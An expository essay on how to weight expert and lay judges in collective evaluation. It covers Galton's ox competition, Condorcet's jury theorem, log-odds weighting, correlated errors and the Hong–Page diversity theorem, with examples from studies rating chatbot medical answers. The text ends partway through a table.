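# Weighting expert and lay judgement in collective evaluation

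## What counts as an expert, a crowd and a fair comparison

Collective evaluation means putting one question to several people and combining their answers into a single judgement. Juries, grant panels and forecasting tournaments do this, as do groups of raters who mark the output of AI systems. Statisticians call the combining step aggregation, and the usual rules are a majority vote, a mean or a median. The organiser also has to decide whether a specialist's answer counts for more than a lay person's. Equal weighting counts every judge the same, while deference gives the specialist all the weight.

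A study of medical advice from chatbots shows how much the choice of judges can affect an evaluation. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patients' questions from an online health service, had GPT-3 (a language model from 2020) answer them, and asked four practising physicians whether each answer was accurate. Their paper, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The physicians' ratings put 44 per cent of the answers in a low-accuracy class. When 96 lay participants read a selection of answers without knowing who wrote them, they called the low-accuracy ones valid 87 per cent of the time and doctors' answers valid 81 per cent of the time. If the four physicians and the lay participants had voted as one panel with equal votes, they would have passed most of the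 answers that the physicians alone marked down.

Lay raters are sometimes stricter than doctors, which complicates the case for letting doctors outvote everyone else. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) had three groups look for bias in 238 answers by Google's Med-PaLM 2, some of them to questions written to provoke bias. By majority vote within each group, clinicians found bias in 4 answers, specialists in health equity in 19, and ordinary consumers in 50. There was no answer key, so the consumers may have seen slights that the clinicians missed, or they may have been over-cautious. It is also unclear whether the clinicians or the health equity specialists should get the extra votes.

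### Three meanings of "expert"

People use the word "expert" in at least three senses. It can mean someone with credentials, such as degrees, rank, years of experience, publications or reputation. It can mean someone with a track record of measured accuracy on earlier questions whose answers are now known. It can also mean someone skilled at the task at hand, and neither a diploma nor a record on quite different questions guarantees that skill. Welsh (2012), in *Expertise and the Wisdom of Crowds*, notes that expertise is surprisingly hard to define and that people commonly confuse it with length of experience.

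A rater can have expert credentials without having shown skill at the task a study sets. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, recruited five licensed physicians to rate chatbot answers to questions from an internet forum. Most were residents, still in specialist training, and their fields included radiology and anaesthetics. A radiologist trains to read scans, and only a test could show whether that makes her good at rating a chatbot's answers to forum questions.

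The term "expert" is clearest when it means a person with specialist training or experience in the matter judged, and "lay judge" when it means a person without such training, with accuracy measured separately. Superforecasters are neither. They are generalists whom tournament organisers select for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, so they have a track record but no subject credentials. There is good evidence of their skill on questions like those in the earlier tournaments, but much less on, say, whether a dose is safe for a patient with bad kidneys. If superforecasters outperform experts, that is therefore no evidence that ordinary lay judges would have done so.

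### Galton's ox, and four contests that people confuse

The most famous crowd in this literature is the visitors to a 1906 livestock show in Plymouth who paid sixpence each to guess what a fat ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. The statistician Francis Galton later borrowed their entry cards, but the figures usually quoted from his analysis contain small errors he made. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and found 787 usable entries with a median of 1,208 lb and a mean of 1,197 lb, which was the ox's actual dressed weight.

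Some of the competitors were butchers and farmers with great skill at judging cattle, so this isn't a story of amateurs beating experts, though people like to tell it that way. Galton supposed that most of the guesses came from such skilled people, according to *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of Karl Pearson's biography of him. His published table pools everyone's guesses, so it doesn't show whether the butchers did better than the passers-by.

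The ox competition does show that the verdict on a crowd depends on whom it is compared with. Half of the entries missed by 35 lb or more, so the median, 11 lb out, was comfortably more accurate than the typical entry. But one competitor won the prize by guessing the exact weight, 1,197 lb, which was closer than the median and the same as the mean. No one could have identified the winner before the weighing, though.

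A smaller, invented example shows how the contests differ. Four lay visitors guess 1,097, 1,157, 1,257 and 1,317 lb for the same ox. Their individual guesses are poor, off by 80 lb on average, but their mean is 1,207 lb, only 10 lb too high. Four butchers guess 1,167, 1,177, 1,201 and 1,243 lb.

| Opponent of the lay mean (10 lb out) | Opponent's error | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| The average butcher | 25 lb | Lay crowd |
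| The best butcher | 4 lb | Butcher |
| One butcher, picked in advance at random | 4, 20, 30 or 46 lb | Lay crowd, three times in four |
| The mean of all four butchers | 0 lb | Butchers |

The lay crowd beats the average butcher because its high guesses cancel its low ones, while a single butcher's error remains. This advantage disappears if the butchers' guesses are averaged too. A crowd's win over the average expert may therefore reflect only the benefit of averaging. Testing who knows more requires comparing the crowd with an equally large group of experts.

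A comparison with the best expert has the opposite fault. Someone in any group will be nearest, if only by luck, and the organiser learns who it was too late to use their judgement. If she can afford only one specialist, the realistic comparison is with the expert she would pick in advance, and the result depends on how well she picks. If past accuracy leads her to the butcher who is 4 lb out, she should ignore the crowd. The ox competition could not have helped her choose, because each person guessed only once, about one animal, and nobody had a track record. If ten lay judges cost as much as one physician, comparing ten with one is sensible for someone with a budget, though it doesn't show that lay people understand medicine.

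Comparing equal numbers of experts and lay people is still unfair if the two groups are answering different questions. In Welsh's study of reviews from an arts festival, professional critics gave shows 3.55 stars on average and amateurs gave 4.33. Welsh points out that critics may be rating artistic merit while amateurs rate their own enjoyment, and that amateurs mostly choose shows they expect to like, so the gap may not mean that amateurs are easier to please. Afolabi and colleagues' comparison of three chatbots has the same problem. Physicians' ratings distinguished between the chatbots, while ten lay raters liked all three about equally. But the physicians scored things like medical accuracy and potential harm, and the lay raters scored trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice, so the results can't show which group is more discerning.

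Shekar and colleagues' study has a different limit. It used the physicians' marks as the answer key, so no other group could score higher than the physicians, and the study cannot measure how often the physicians were right. It is still good evidence that lay people accept answers physicians reject.

### Random error, shared bias and error correlation

The four visitors' guesses fell on both sides of the truth. Statisticians call this scatter random error, and averaging is very good at removing it. Now suppose that all four forget that the hide comes off before the weighing, and each guesses 40 lb higher. Their mean rises to 1,247 lb, which is 50 lb too high and further out than even the average butcher. This is shared bias, an error in the same direction across a group. Averaging does not reduce it, even with a thousand more visitors who have the same misconception.

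Experts have shared biases too. Shekar and colleagues found that physicians who knew which answers came from an AI system scored those answers well below the doctors' answers for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians, who marked the answers without labels, found no significant difference. The two groups were different people, so the label may not explain the whole gap. But the physicians who set the accuracy standard in the opening case were in the group that knew, so some of that 44 per cent may reflect a dislike of chatbots. If all four physicians shared that dislike, combining their scores would not remove its effect.

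In most real groups, judges' errors are partly independent and partly shared. Error correlation is the degree to which judges make the same mistakes on the same questions, and even a small correlation can make the group's average much less accurate. The guesses at Plymouth had a standard deviation of about 62 lb. If the entrants' errors were unrelated, the mean of 787 guesses would typically miss by about 2 lb. With a correlation of just 0.1 between any two entrants, it would typically miss by about 20 lb, the same as the mean of ten unrelated guesses. Estimating the correlation requires the same people to answer many questions, so guesses about one ox are not enough.

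### Measuring accuracy, and measuring agreement

The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy when judges give probabilities. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over questions, so lower is better. Suppose a visitor at Plymouth had given an 80 per cent chance that the ox would weigh more than 1,200 lb. It weighed 1,197 lb, so the outcome is 0 and the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A visitor who said 30 per cent would score 0.09. Someone who says 50 per cent to every question always scores 0.25, which is better than the first visitor's score. A single question is weak evidence of skill, though, because a good forecaster who says 80 per cent should be wrong one time in five.

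A Brier score can't be calculated without a known outcome, so when there is none, researchers tend to report inter-rater agreement, which is how far judges give the same answers. The common statistics correct for chance by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest value that difference could take. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

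The correction for chance can change the result greatly depending on how chance is defined. Say two doctors each flag 5 of 100 answers as unsafe, with only one answer in common. They agree on 92 answers. If chance means tossing a coin for each answer, expected agreement is 50 per cent and the statistic is 0.84. If it means flagging at random at the doctors' actual rate of 5 per cent, expected agreement is 90.5 per cent and the statistic is 0.16. *A Toolbox* reports a similar gap in physicians' ratings of bias, which score 0.79 on Randolph's kappa and 0.06 on Krippendorff's alpha, both standard measures of agreement.

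Agreement also depends heavily on what evaluators are asked. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator compared physicians' and a chatbot's answers to 70 questions about drug treatment. They agreed almost perfectly that the physicians' answers were better (alpha 0.94), but much less on which answers contained factual errors (alpha 0.49). The beginner flagged errors in 46 per cent of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33 per cent and the expert in 56 per cent. The expert may have caught more errors or may just have been stricter.

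*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) points out that a panel can agree and still be wrong. In that study, two clinicians judged whether 50 AI answers handled uncertainty properly. One approved 52 per cent and the other 70 per cent, and their kappa was 0.47. At least one of them must have been wrong about some answers, but even perfect agreement would not have shown that either was right.

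*What Users Cannot See* (2026) contains a subtler version of the comparison between a crowd and a single butcher. On the hardest of its three scales for rating a chatbot's emotional support, two human experts agreed with each other at 0.40, while AI judges agreed with the average of the two experts at 0.63 or more. The study warns against concluding that the AI judges had overtaken the experts, because averaging smooths out each expert's quirks and so makes the average easier to match than one person's ratings.

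### Three kinds of question

How much an organiser can learn from any of this depends on the question she asks the panel. Some questions have answers that somebody will check, such as the weight of an ox or whether a company releases a product by June. On these questions, judges build up track records and Brier scores. The organiser can also include seed questions, whose answers she already knows, and weight each judge by measured accuracy, which is called performance weighting. Only questions with checkable answers provide direct evidence about who is more accurate.

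Other questions, such as whether a patient who followed a piece of advice would have come to harm, have an answer that nobody can check yet. The evidence is indirect: the judges' accuracy on seed questions that resemble the real one, agreement among the judges, and the quality of the reasons they give. Accuracy on seed questions is weaker evidence the less those questions resemble the real one.

Value questions are about what is acceptable or preferable, and no outcome can show that an answer to them is right or wrong. A survey can usefully establish what people prefer and whether they still prefer it after learning more, but not whether their preferences are correct. Giving experts more weight on these questions therefore needs a justification other than that they are right more often.

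The question "Is this answer safe?" combines all three. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) gives the example of a parent who asks how to manage a child's fever, and a chatbot that fails to mention that a baby under three months with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care. This is established medicine, and a lay rater who doesn't know it can't notice the omission, so giving the physician extra weight is easy to defend on this point. Nobody has checked whether this parent would have waited too long. The physician's training doesn't settle how many needless hospital trips to accept in order to catch one sick baby, because that is a value question.

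This may be part of why experts disagree so much about safety in particular. In *IndoNutriQA* (2026), three nutrition professionals scoring the same AI answers gave average safety scores of 2.94, 3.88 and 4.66, with a kappa of 0.16. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40, and was lowest on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third stressed cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is about values and better measurement won't remove it, so averaging the three scores produces a compromise that erases what each psychiatrist thinks.

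They may be right, though three interviews are weak evidence for the claim. One of those approaches might keep more patients alive than the others. If so, the disagreement is partly about a fact, which raters could not judge from a single reply. Checking it would require following patients for months or years.

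## The mathematics of votes and averages

An organiser could calculate exactly how much an expert's answer should count if she knew how accurate each judge was and how strongly their errors were correlated. She rarely knows either, but the calculation still shows which facts about a panel matter most and how accurate an expert must be to outweigh several lay judges.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

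The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the oldest result in 1785. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) gives a modern version with five assumptions: there are two possible answers, one of them correct; each is equally likely to be correct before anyone votes; every voter has the same probability p of being right; the voters decide independently; and the group adopts the majority's answer. As the group grows, its accuracy rises towards 100 per cent if p is above one half and falls towards zero if p is below one half.

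Suppose a voter is right 60 per cent of the time, and two independent voters of the same accuracy join her. The newcomers change the result only if both disagree with her. They correct a wrong vote with probability 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.144 and overturn a right one with probability 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.096, so accuracy rises by the difference, from 60 to 64.8 per cent. When two voters join any odd-sized group, they can change the result only if the group has split by a single vote. If each voter is right with probability p, the newcomers are always p/(1 − p) times as likely to correct the result as to make it wrong.

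For N voters (an odd number, to avoid ties), the chance of a correct majority is the sum of C(N, h) pʰ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʰ over every h from (N + 1)/2 to N. Here h is the number of correct votes and C(N, h) is the number of ways to choose h of the N voters.

| Voters | Each right 45% of the time | Each right 60% | Each right 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 43% | 65% | 90% |
| 9 | 38% | 73% | 98% |
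| 17 | 34% | 80% | 99.7% |
| 101 | 16% | 98% | over 99.9% |

It takes 17 independent lay voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time to match one expert who is right 80 per cent of the time. Matching three such experts takes about 39 lay voters. The most important comparison in the table is between the first two columns, which show that with 101 voters, a fall in individual accuracy from 60 to 45 per cent takes the majority from almost always right to usually wrong.

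People can do worse than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question when the question misleads them. If the physicians' marks were correct, Shekar and colleagues' lay participants were right about the low-accuracy chatbot answers only 13 per cent of the time. A bigger lay panel would have accepted almost all of those answers as accurate.

Grofman and colleagues report a generalised theorem that allows voters to differ in accuracy. In a very large group, the majority is almost certain to be right as long as the voters' average accuracy is above one half. In a small group, the majority can be wrong more often than right even when the average is above one half. For example, if one voter is always right and two are each right 28 per cent of the time, their average accuracy is 52 per cent, but the majority is right only 48 per cent of the time, because the two weaker voters outvote the perfect one whenever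 both are wrong.

### How many votes an expert is worth

Bayes' rule shows how to weight judges who differ in accuracy by treating each vote as evidence about a claim. The odds on the claim after a vote equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that vote if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time votes yes. She would do so with probability 0.8 if yes were correct and 0.2 if it weren't, so her vote multiplies the odds on yes by 0.8/0.2, or 4. A lay judge who is right 60 per cent of the time multiplies the odds on his answer by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the votes are independent, the factors multiply. Three no votes from such lay judges have a combined factor of 1.5³, or 3.375, which is less than 4, so yes is still more likely to be correct, with a probability of 54 per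 cent. A fourth raises the combined factor to 5.06, and the probability of yes falls to 44 per cent.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so that each judge has a weight that the organiser can add up:

w = ln(p/(1 − p))

The log-odds weight of a judge who is right with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Nitzan and Paroush, in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984), showed that for independent votes on two equally likely answers, no rule is right more often than choosing the side with the greater total weight. An expert who is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.386, and a lay judge who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.405, so the expert counts as about 3.4 lay votes.

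| Judge's accuracy | Factor on the odds | Log-odds weight | Worth in 60%-accurate lay votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.405 | 1 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 0.847 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.386 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.197 | 5.4 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.595 | 11.3 |

A judge who is right 50 per cent of the time gets no weight, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight, so his yes counts as a no. Weights rise steeply as accuracy nears 100 per cent, so an expert's influence more than doubles if her accuracy is estimated at 99 per cent when it is really 90. Estimating accuracy from past answers is itself hard.

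Replacing the expert takes 17 lay judges, even though her vote counts as only 3.4 of theirs, because the 17 seldom all agree. On average, about 10.2 of them are right and 6.8 are wrong, so the correct answer leads by just 3.4 votes. When judges are equally accurate and independent, the strength of the evidence depends only on the lead, so a vote of 103 to 98 is exactly as convincing as a vote of 5 to 0. Few people would believe that of a real panel, probably because they doubt that 201 people's votes are independent.

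The expert alone and the majority of the 17 lay judges are each right about 80 per cent of the time. Combining their votes with log-odds weights raises this to about 86 per cent. Under these weights, the expert's vote decides the outcome when the lay judges split by a margin of one or three votes, and they overrule her when they oppose her by five or more.

When one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, the weights stay the same but the threshold changes. If passing an unsafe answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a safe one, the organiser should pass an answer only when the odds that it is safe are above 10 to 1. When the expert and two lay judges all vote "safe", the odds are 9 to 1, which is too low. A third lay vote of "safe" raises them to 13.5 to 1.

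Using a single p also assumes that a judge is equally accurate whichever answer is correct, which is doubtful for safety ratings. A cautious judge might flag 95 per cent of unsafe answers but also 40 per cent of safe ones. Her flag multiplies the odds that an answer is unsafe by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, while her approval multiplies the odds that it is safe by 0.60/0.05, or 12, so her approvals deserve much more weight than her flags. The consumers in *A Toolbox*, who found far more bias than the clinicians did, may have been judges of this kind.

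### When to follow the expert alone

Lay votes can never change the result when the expert's log-odds weight is greater than all the other judges' weights added together. The best rule is then to follow the expert alone. For example, an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time should decide alone on a panel with up to three lay judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time. If the expert is right 99 per cent of the time, this holds for up to eleven such lay judges.

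Whether the condition holds depends on the rest of the panel as well as the expert. Shapley and Grofman consider three judges with accuracies of 55, 60 and 70 per cent. The best rule is to follow the third judge, since a majority vote would be right only 67 per cent of the time. If the first judge improves to 65 per cent, the best rule becomes a simple majority, which is right 72 per cent of the time. The third judge's weight hasn't changed, but the other two can now outvote her when they agree.

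In another of their examples, two judges are right 90 per cent of the time and three are right 60 per cent of the time. An equal vote of all five is right 87.7 per cent of the time, less often than either strong judge alone. The best rule is to follow the two strong judges when they agree and let a majority of the other three decide when they don't, which gives the right answer 92.7 per cent of the time. Many different sets of weights produce this rule, so the organiser needs only rough estimates of accuracy.

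The organiser often doesn't know how accurate each judge is, but she may be able to rank them by accuracy. Mathematicians have studied this case by drawing the judges' accuracies at random and asking how often each rule is the best possible one. Their "expert rule" is to follow the most accurate member of the panel, whatever that person's credentials, and it assumes that the organiser knows who that is.

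*The Optimality of the Expert and Majority Rules Under Exponentially Distributed Competence* (Sapir, 1998) drew the log-odds weights from an exponential distribution, in which small weights are common and large ones rare. With n judges, the expert rule is then the best rule with probability n/2ⁿ⁻¹. For three judges, this probability is 75 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for majority rule. For five judges, the figures are 31 per cent and 1 per cent, and for eleven they are about 1 per cent and one in a hundred million. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) found the same pattern for accuracies spread evenly between 50 and 100 per cent.

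These figures measure how likely a rule is to be optimal, not how accurate it is, so they support deference less strongly than they appear to. A rule is optimal in this sense only if it gives the better answer for every possible split of the votes. In an eleven-person panel, for example, majority rule is not optimal if it is wrong to side with the six weakest members against the five strongest, even though that split may hardly ever occur. Berend and Sapir (2002), in *Expert Rule Versus Majority Rule Under Partial Information, II*, warn that such probabilities do not show that one rule is better than another.

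A rule can be more likely to be optimal and still be less accurate on average. If judges' accuracies are evenly spread, the expert rule, which follows the most accurate judge, is right 91.7 per cent of the time on average on a panel of five, and majority rule 89.6 per cent. On a panel of 15, the expert rule is right 96.9 per cent of the time and majority rule 98.3 per cent. The expert rule is still more than 100,000 times as likely to be optimal on the larger panel, but both rules almost always fall short of the optimal rule there, and majority rule falls short by less on average.

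Berend and Sapir also show that the distribution of skill matters. When they simulated panels of five drawn from a population where most judges were barely better than chance, the expert rule was optimal in 98 per cent of panels and majority rule in almost none. When most judges in the population were nearly always right, majority rule was optimal in 40 per cent and the expert rule in almost none. In small panels, then, following one person makes most sense when skill is rare. Their abstract describes the expert rule as far more likely to be optimal for any value of the distribution's parameter, but that holds only once the panel is large enough.

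### Averages of numerical estimates

When judges give numbers, the usual measure of a method's accuracy is its mean squared error, the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth. Suppose that n judges share a bias b, that each judge's error varies around that bias with standard deviation σ, and that the correlation between any two judges' errors is r. The mean squared error of their average is

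b² + σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

The first term comes from the shared bias and does not depend on n. The second is the variance of the average. The variance of the sum of n errors is made up of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², and dividing the total by n² gives the second term. This term falls to σ²/n if the errors are uncorrelated, but stays at σ² for any number of judges if they are perfectly correlated.

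If experts have no bias and a standard deviation of 10, and lay judges have a shared bias of 5 and a standard deviation of 20, all with uncorrelated errors, then one expert has a mean squared error of 100 and one lay judge has 425. The average of six lay judges has an error of 25 + 400/6, or 91.7, which is lower than the single expert's. Sixteen lay judges match two experts, whose error is 50, and 48 match three, whose error is 33.3. No number of lay judges can match five experts, whose error is 20, because the lay average's error never falls below the squared bias of 25.

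The number of lay judges needed to match one expert therefore depends on how many experts the organiser already has. When she is choosing between one expert and a handful of lay judges, small differences in bias matter little because their random errors are much larger. In large groups the random errors mostly cancel, so the result depends mainly on bias.

An organiser can also combine the scores of expert and lay judges. If the judges are unbiased and their errors are uncorrelated, the best weights are inversely proportional to the variances, so an expert with a standard deviation of 10 should count as much as four lay judges with a standard deviation of 20. Martini and Sprenger (2015), in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, point out that organisers will rarely know the variances well enough to do this. They describe work by Klein and Sprenger showing that rough weights are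 still more accurate than the plain mean if each judge's share lies between an equal share and the ideal one, even if the weights put some judges in the wrong order.

With one expert and four lay judges, the expert's weight can be well off the ideal and still improve on the plain mean. If the lay judges' bias is ignored, the plain mean has an error of 68. Giving the expert half the total weight, which is ideal, lowers the error to 50, and giving her a third lowers it to 55.6. Giving her more than 80 per cent is worse than using the plain mean, and deferring to her entirely raises the error to 100. Including the lay judges' shared bias of 5 raises her ideal share only to 56 per cent.

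In *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014), Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues use a more general version of the error formula, in which every judge has a separate bias and variance. They call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' estimates has a smaller expected squared error than the estimate of one member picked at random. Some members can be more likely to be picked than others, so the definition covers an organiser who usually, but not always, finds the best judge. They conclude that a weighted average almost always beats trying to pick the best member, unless the organiser can identify that person with certainty.

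A crowd can be wise by this definition and still be inaccurate. The six lay judges are a wise crowd because their error together is 91.7, while one of them alone would have an error of 425. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed a sports betting experiment whose participants had systematic biases, and found that the crowd was wise compared with its members even though it was not particularly accurate.

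### Correlation and the number of effective votes

When judges' errors are correlated, a group of judges is worth fewer independent judges than it has members. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives the equivalent number as n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the size of the group and r is the correlation between errors. At a correlation of 0.1, ten judges are worth 5.3 independent ones, 100 are worth 9.2, and no number is worth more than ten. At a correlation of 0.3, the limit is 3.3. This limit is why the 787 guesses at Plymouth could have been worth so few independent ones.

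Correlated errors can reverse the comparison between experts and lay judges. If the lay judges' errors have a correlation of 0.1, it takes eleven of them to beat the single expert with an error of 100, and at 0.2 no number of them can. Experts who trained together or read the same journals may also make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, five experts have an error of 60 instead of 20, and adding more experts can't bring it below 50. Seventeen lay judges with uncorrelated errors would then beat any panel of these experts, despite the lay judges' bias. An organiser who knows only that each expert is more accurate than each lay judge can't tell which large panel will do better.

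A poor judge may also be a better addition than a good one. Suppose the organiser has one expert and can add one more judge. A second expert whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first one's lowers the mean squared error only from 100 to 90. A lay judge with a bias of 5, a standard deviation of 20 and errors unrelated to the expert's lowers it to 81, provided that the lay estimate gets about a fifth of the weight. Davis-Stober and colleagues find that the ideal crowd has errors as negatively correlated as possible, so that one member's overestimate tends to offset another's underestimate. For large groups, *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* finds a linear trade-off between the diversity of the forecasts and the forecasters' accuracy. The Hong–Page theorem, a better-known argument for diversity, instead models people searching for solutions.

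The conversion is only a rough guide for yes-or-no votes. With a correlation of 0.1, the 17 lay voters who matched an expert are worth about 6.5 independent votes, and their majority is right about 70 per cent of the time instead of 80. Other patterns of dependence can make a majority more accurate. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom is sure to be wrong, though nobody knows which. The other two are each right 90 per cent of the time. Each voter is right 60 per cent of the time overall, yet their majority is right 81 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for three independent voters of the same accuracy, although a unanimous vote is always wrong.

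Copying is a more common kind of dependence, and even a modest amount can make a large group much less accurate. Grofman and colleagues describe a group in which each member follows an opinion leader with probability 0.2 and otherwise votes independently, with an accuracy of 60 per cent. When the leader is wrong, only the independent voters can be right, so correct votes make up 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 per cent, of the total and the majority is wrong. A very large group is therefore right only as often as its leader. If only 15 per cent copied, 51 per cent of the votes would be correct even when the leader was wrong, and a large enough group would almost always be right.

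If a huge crowd follows an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time, polling the crowd adds nothing to asking her directly. An organiser who wants lay judgement to add something should collect it before the lay judges hear from the expert. Where groups of judges already share information, Shapley and Grofman suggest treating each group as one judge and giving its combined answer a single log-odds weight based on that answer's measured accuracy.

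### Dietrich's objection

Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters are independent and more often right than wrong. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that no single understanding of probability justifies both assumptions. The 60 per cent accuracy in the running example could mean that a voter gets 60 per cent of questions of this kind right, which is plausible and can be tested. But under that reading, votes aren't independent across the whole set of questions, because voters tend to go wrong together on questions where they all see the same misleading evidence, such as a fluent chatbot answer that omits a crucial warning.

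Accuracy could instead mean a voter's chance of being right about this particular question, given the evidence that all the voters share. Independence is then much easier to defend, because the shared evidence is already taken into account and only individual quirks are left. But nobody can then assume that accuracy is above one half, because each voter will probably be wrong if the evidence in this case is misleading.

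Suppose that lay voters are each right with probability 0.7 on three questions in four, and with probability 0.3 on the fourth, where the evidence misleads. They still average 60 per cent. But a majority of 17 such voters is right only about 73 per cent of the time, and a huge crowd approaches 75 per cent, because it is almost always wrong on the misleading questions. Under the original theorem, 17 voters who average 60 per cent would match an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time, but here no lay crowd of any size does.

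Dietrich's own remedy is to weaken the independence assumption, as he and Spiekermann do in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2012). In their theorem, voters are independent once the question and their common influences are fixed, and they only tend to be competent, meaning that questions they find easy are at least as common as questions that mislead them to the same degree. Larger groups are still more accurate than smaller ones under these assumptions, but they no longer approach certainty. In *Jury Theorems* (2016), Dietrich and Spiekermann reject the claim that huge groups are infallible, which earlier theorems had seemed to support.

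Even when votes are correlated, the majority can become almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided the average correlation between voters falls towards zero. That would be a reasonable assumption if each new member brought separate evidence, but it is hard to believe of a hundred raters who all read the same chatbot answer and have no other evidence.

Under the revised theorem, there is still reason to ask more people, but adding lay judges will not necessarily make up for a lack of expertise. It will do so only if the expert is wrong more often than the evidence misleads lay judges, which has to be measured. The objection also applies to experts. If a hundred physicians learned the same mistaken rule, their majority will repeat it, and the log-odds weights will overstate the value of their agreement.

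All these theorems also assume that there is a correct answer. For questions without one, Shapley and Grofman suggest defining the correct choice as the one that a majority of an infinitely large population would make. This turns Condorcet's theorem into a result about sampling: a bigger panel is more likely to reflect what the population thinks. An organiser who adopts this definition for value questions should give the most weight to the judges who best predict majority opinion, and a pollster may well be better at that than a physician.

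## The claim that diverse groups beat able ones

The results on votes and averages assume that each judge submits an answer and the organiser combines the answers. But people also work on problems together, improving on one another's solutions. Hong and Page (2004) modelled this kind of work in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* and found that a team picked at random did better than a team of the best individual performers. Their slogan for the result, "diversity trumps ability", has become a popular argument against relying on experts.

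### A search around a ring

*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), by Grim, Singer and colleagues, replicates the model with a problem represented as a ring of 2,000 positions. Each position is a possible answer, and a random whole number from 1 to 100 gives its quality. A solver is a search rule with three different step lengths between 1 and 12 in a fixed order, so there are 1,320 possible solvers. *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), by the mathematician Abigail Thompson, describes the original simulation as having step lengths up to 20 and teams of ten.

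Suppose a solver with steps 5, 2 and 9 starts at position 112, where the height is 80. It checks 5 places ahead, finds a height of 60 and stays put. It checks 2 places ahead, finds 88 and moves to position 114. It checks 9 places ahead, finds 70 and stays put. It then returns to its first step, 5, and moves to position 119, where the height is 91. If the heights 2, 9 and 5 places beyond that are all lower, the solver is stuck.

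The next team member starts from position 119. If it has the same three step lengths, in any order, it is stuck too. If one of its steps is 7, it can check position 126, which may be higher. The members keep taking turns until none can find a higher position. A team's score is the average height it reaches from all 2,000 starting positions, and an individual's score is the same average for one solver working alone.

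Grim and colleagues' teams of the nine best individuals averaged 92.53 over 1,000 random rings, and their teams of nine random solvers averaged 94.82. The gap is small, but the random team won on 97.6 per cent of the rings. The best solvers on any one ring tend to be alike. On one ring, all nine had steps of 4 and 12, and they used only five different step lengths between them. Nine random solvers would have about 11 of the 12 possible step lengths on average. When a top solver gets stuck, its teammates mostly check positions that it has already checked.

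### The theorem and its assumptions

Hong and Page also published a theorem to explain the simulation. It needs these assumptions:

- All solvers rank the answers in the same way, and none ever moves to a worse one.
- Every solver fails to reach the best answer from at least one starting position.
- From every answer except the best, at least one solver moves on to a different answer.
- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.
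- The organiser can draw any number of copies of a solver, and copies working together do no better than one alone.

The conclusion is that, with probability one, there are group sizes at which a randomly drawn team outperforms an equally large team of the best performers from another random draw.

Thompson uses a die to show why the theorem is less impressive than it sounds. Each face stands for one of six solvers. Fifty throws give a random team that almost certainly includes all six. The able team is the best fifty solvers from 10,000 throws, which will all be copies of the single best one. Copies add nothing, so the theorem compares all six solvers with one of them. It assumes that the six together always find the best answer and that the best solver alone sometimes fails. Page had applied the theorem to a firm picking two hundred employees from thousands of applicants, but a firm's top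 applicants are not copies of one person.

She also found that the theorem was false as first stated, because solvers can shuffle between two equally good answers without improving. Ruling out ties repairs it. Grim and colleagues say that Page's 2007 book already dealt with the problem, but Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, says that the book's wording has the same gap.

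Romaniega argues that the repaired theorem nearly contains its conclusion. His example has four possible answers and three solvers:

| Starting answer | Value | Solver 1 stops at | Solver 2 stops at | Solver 3 stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

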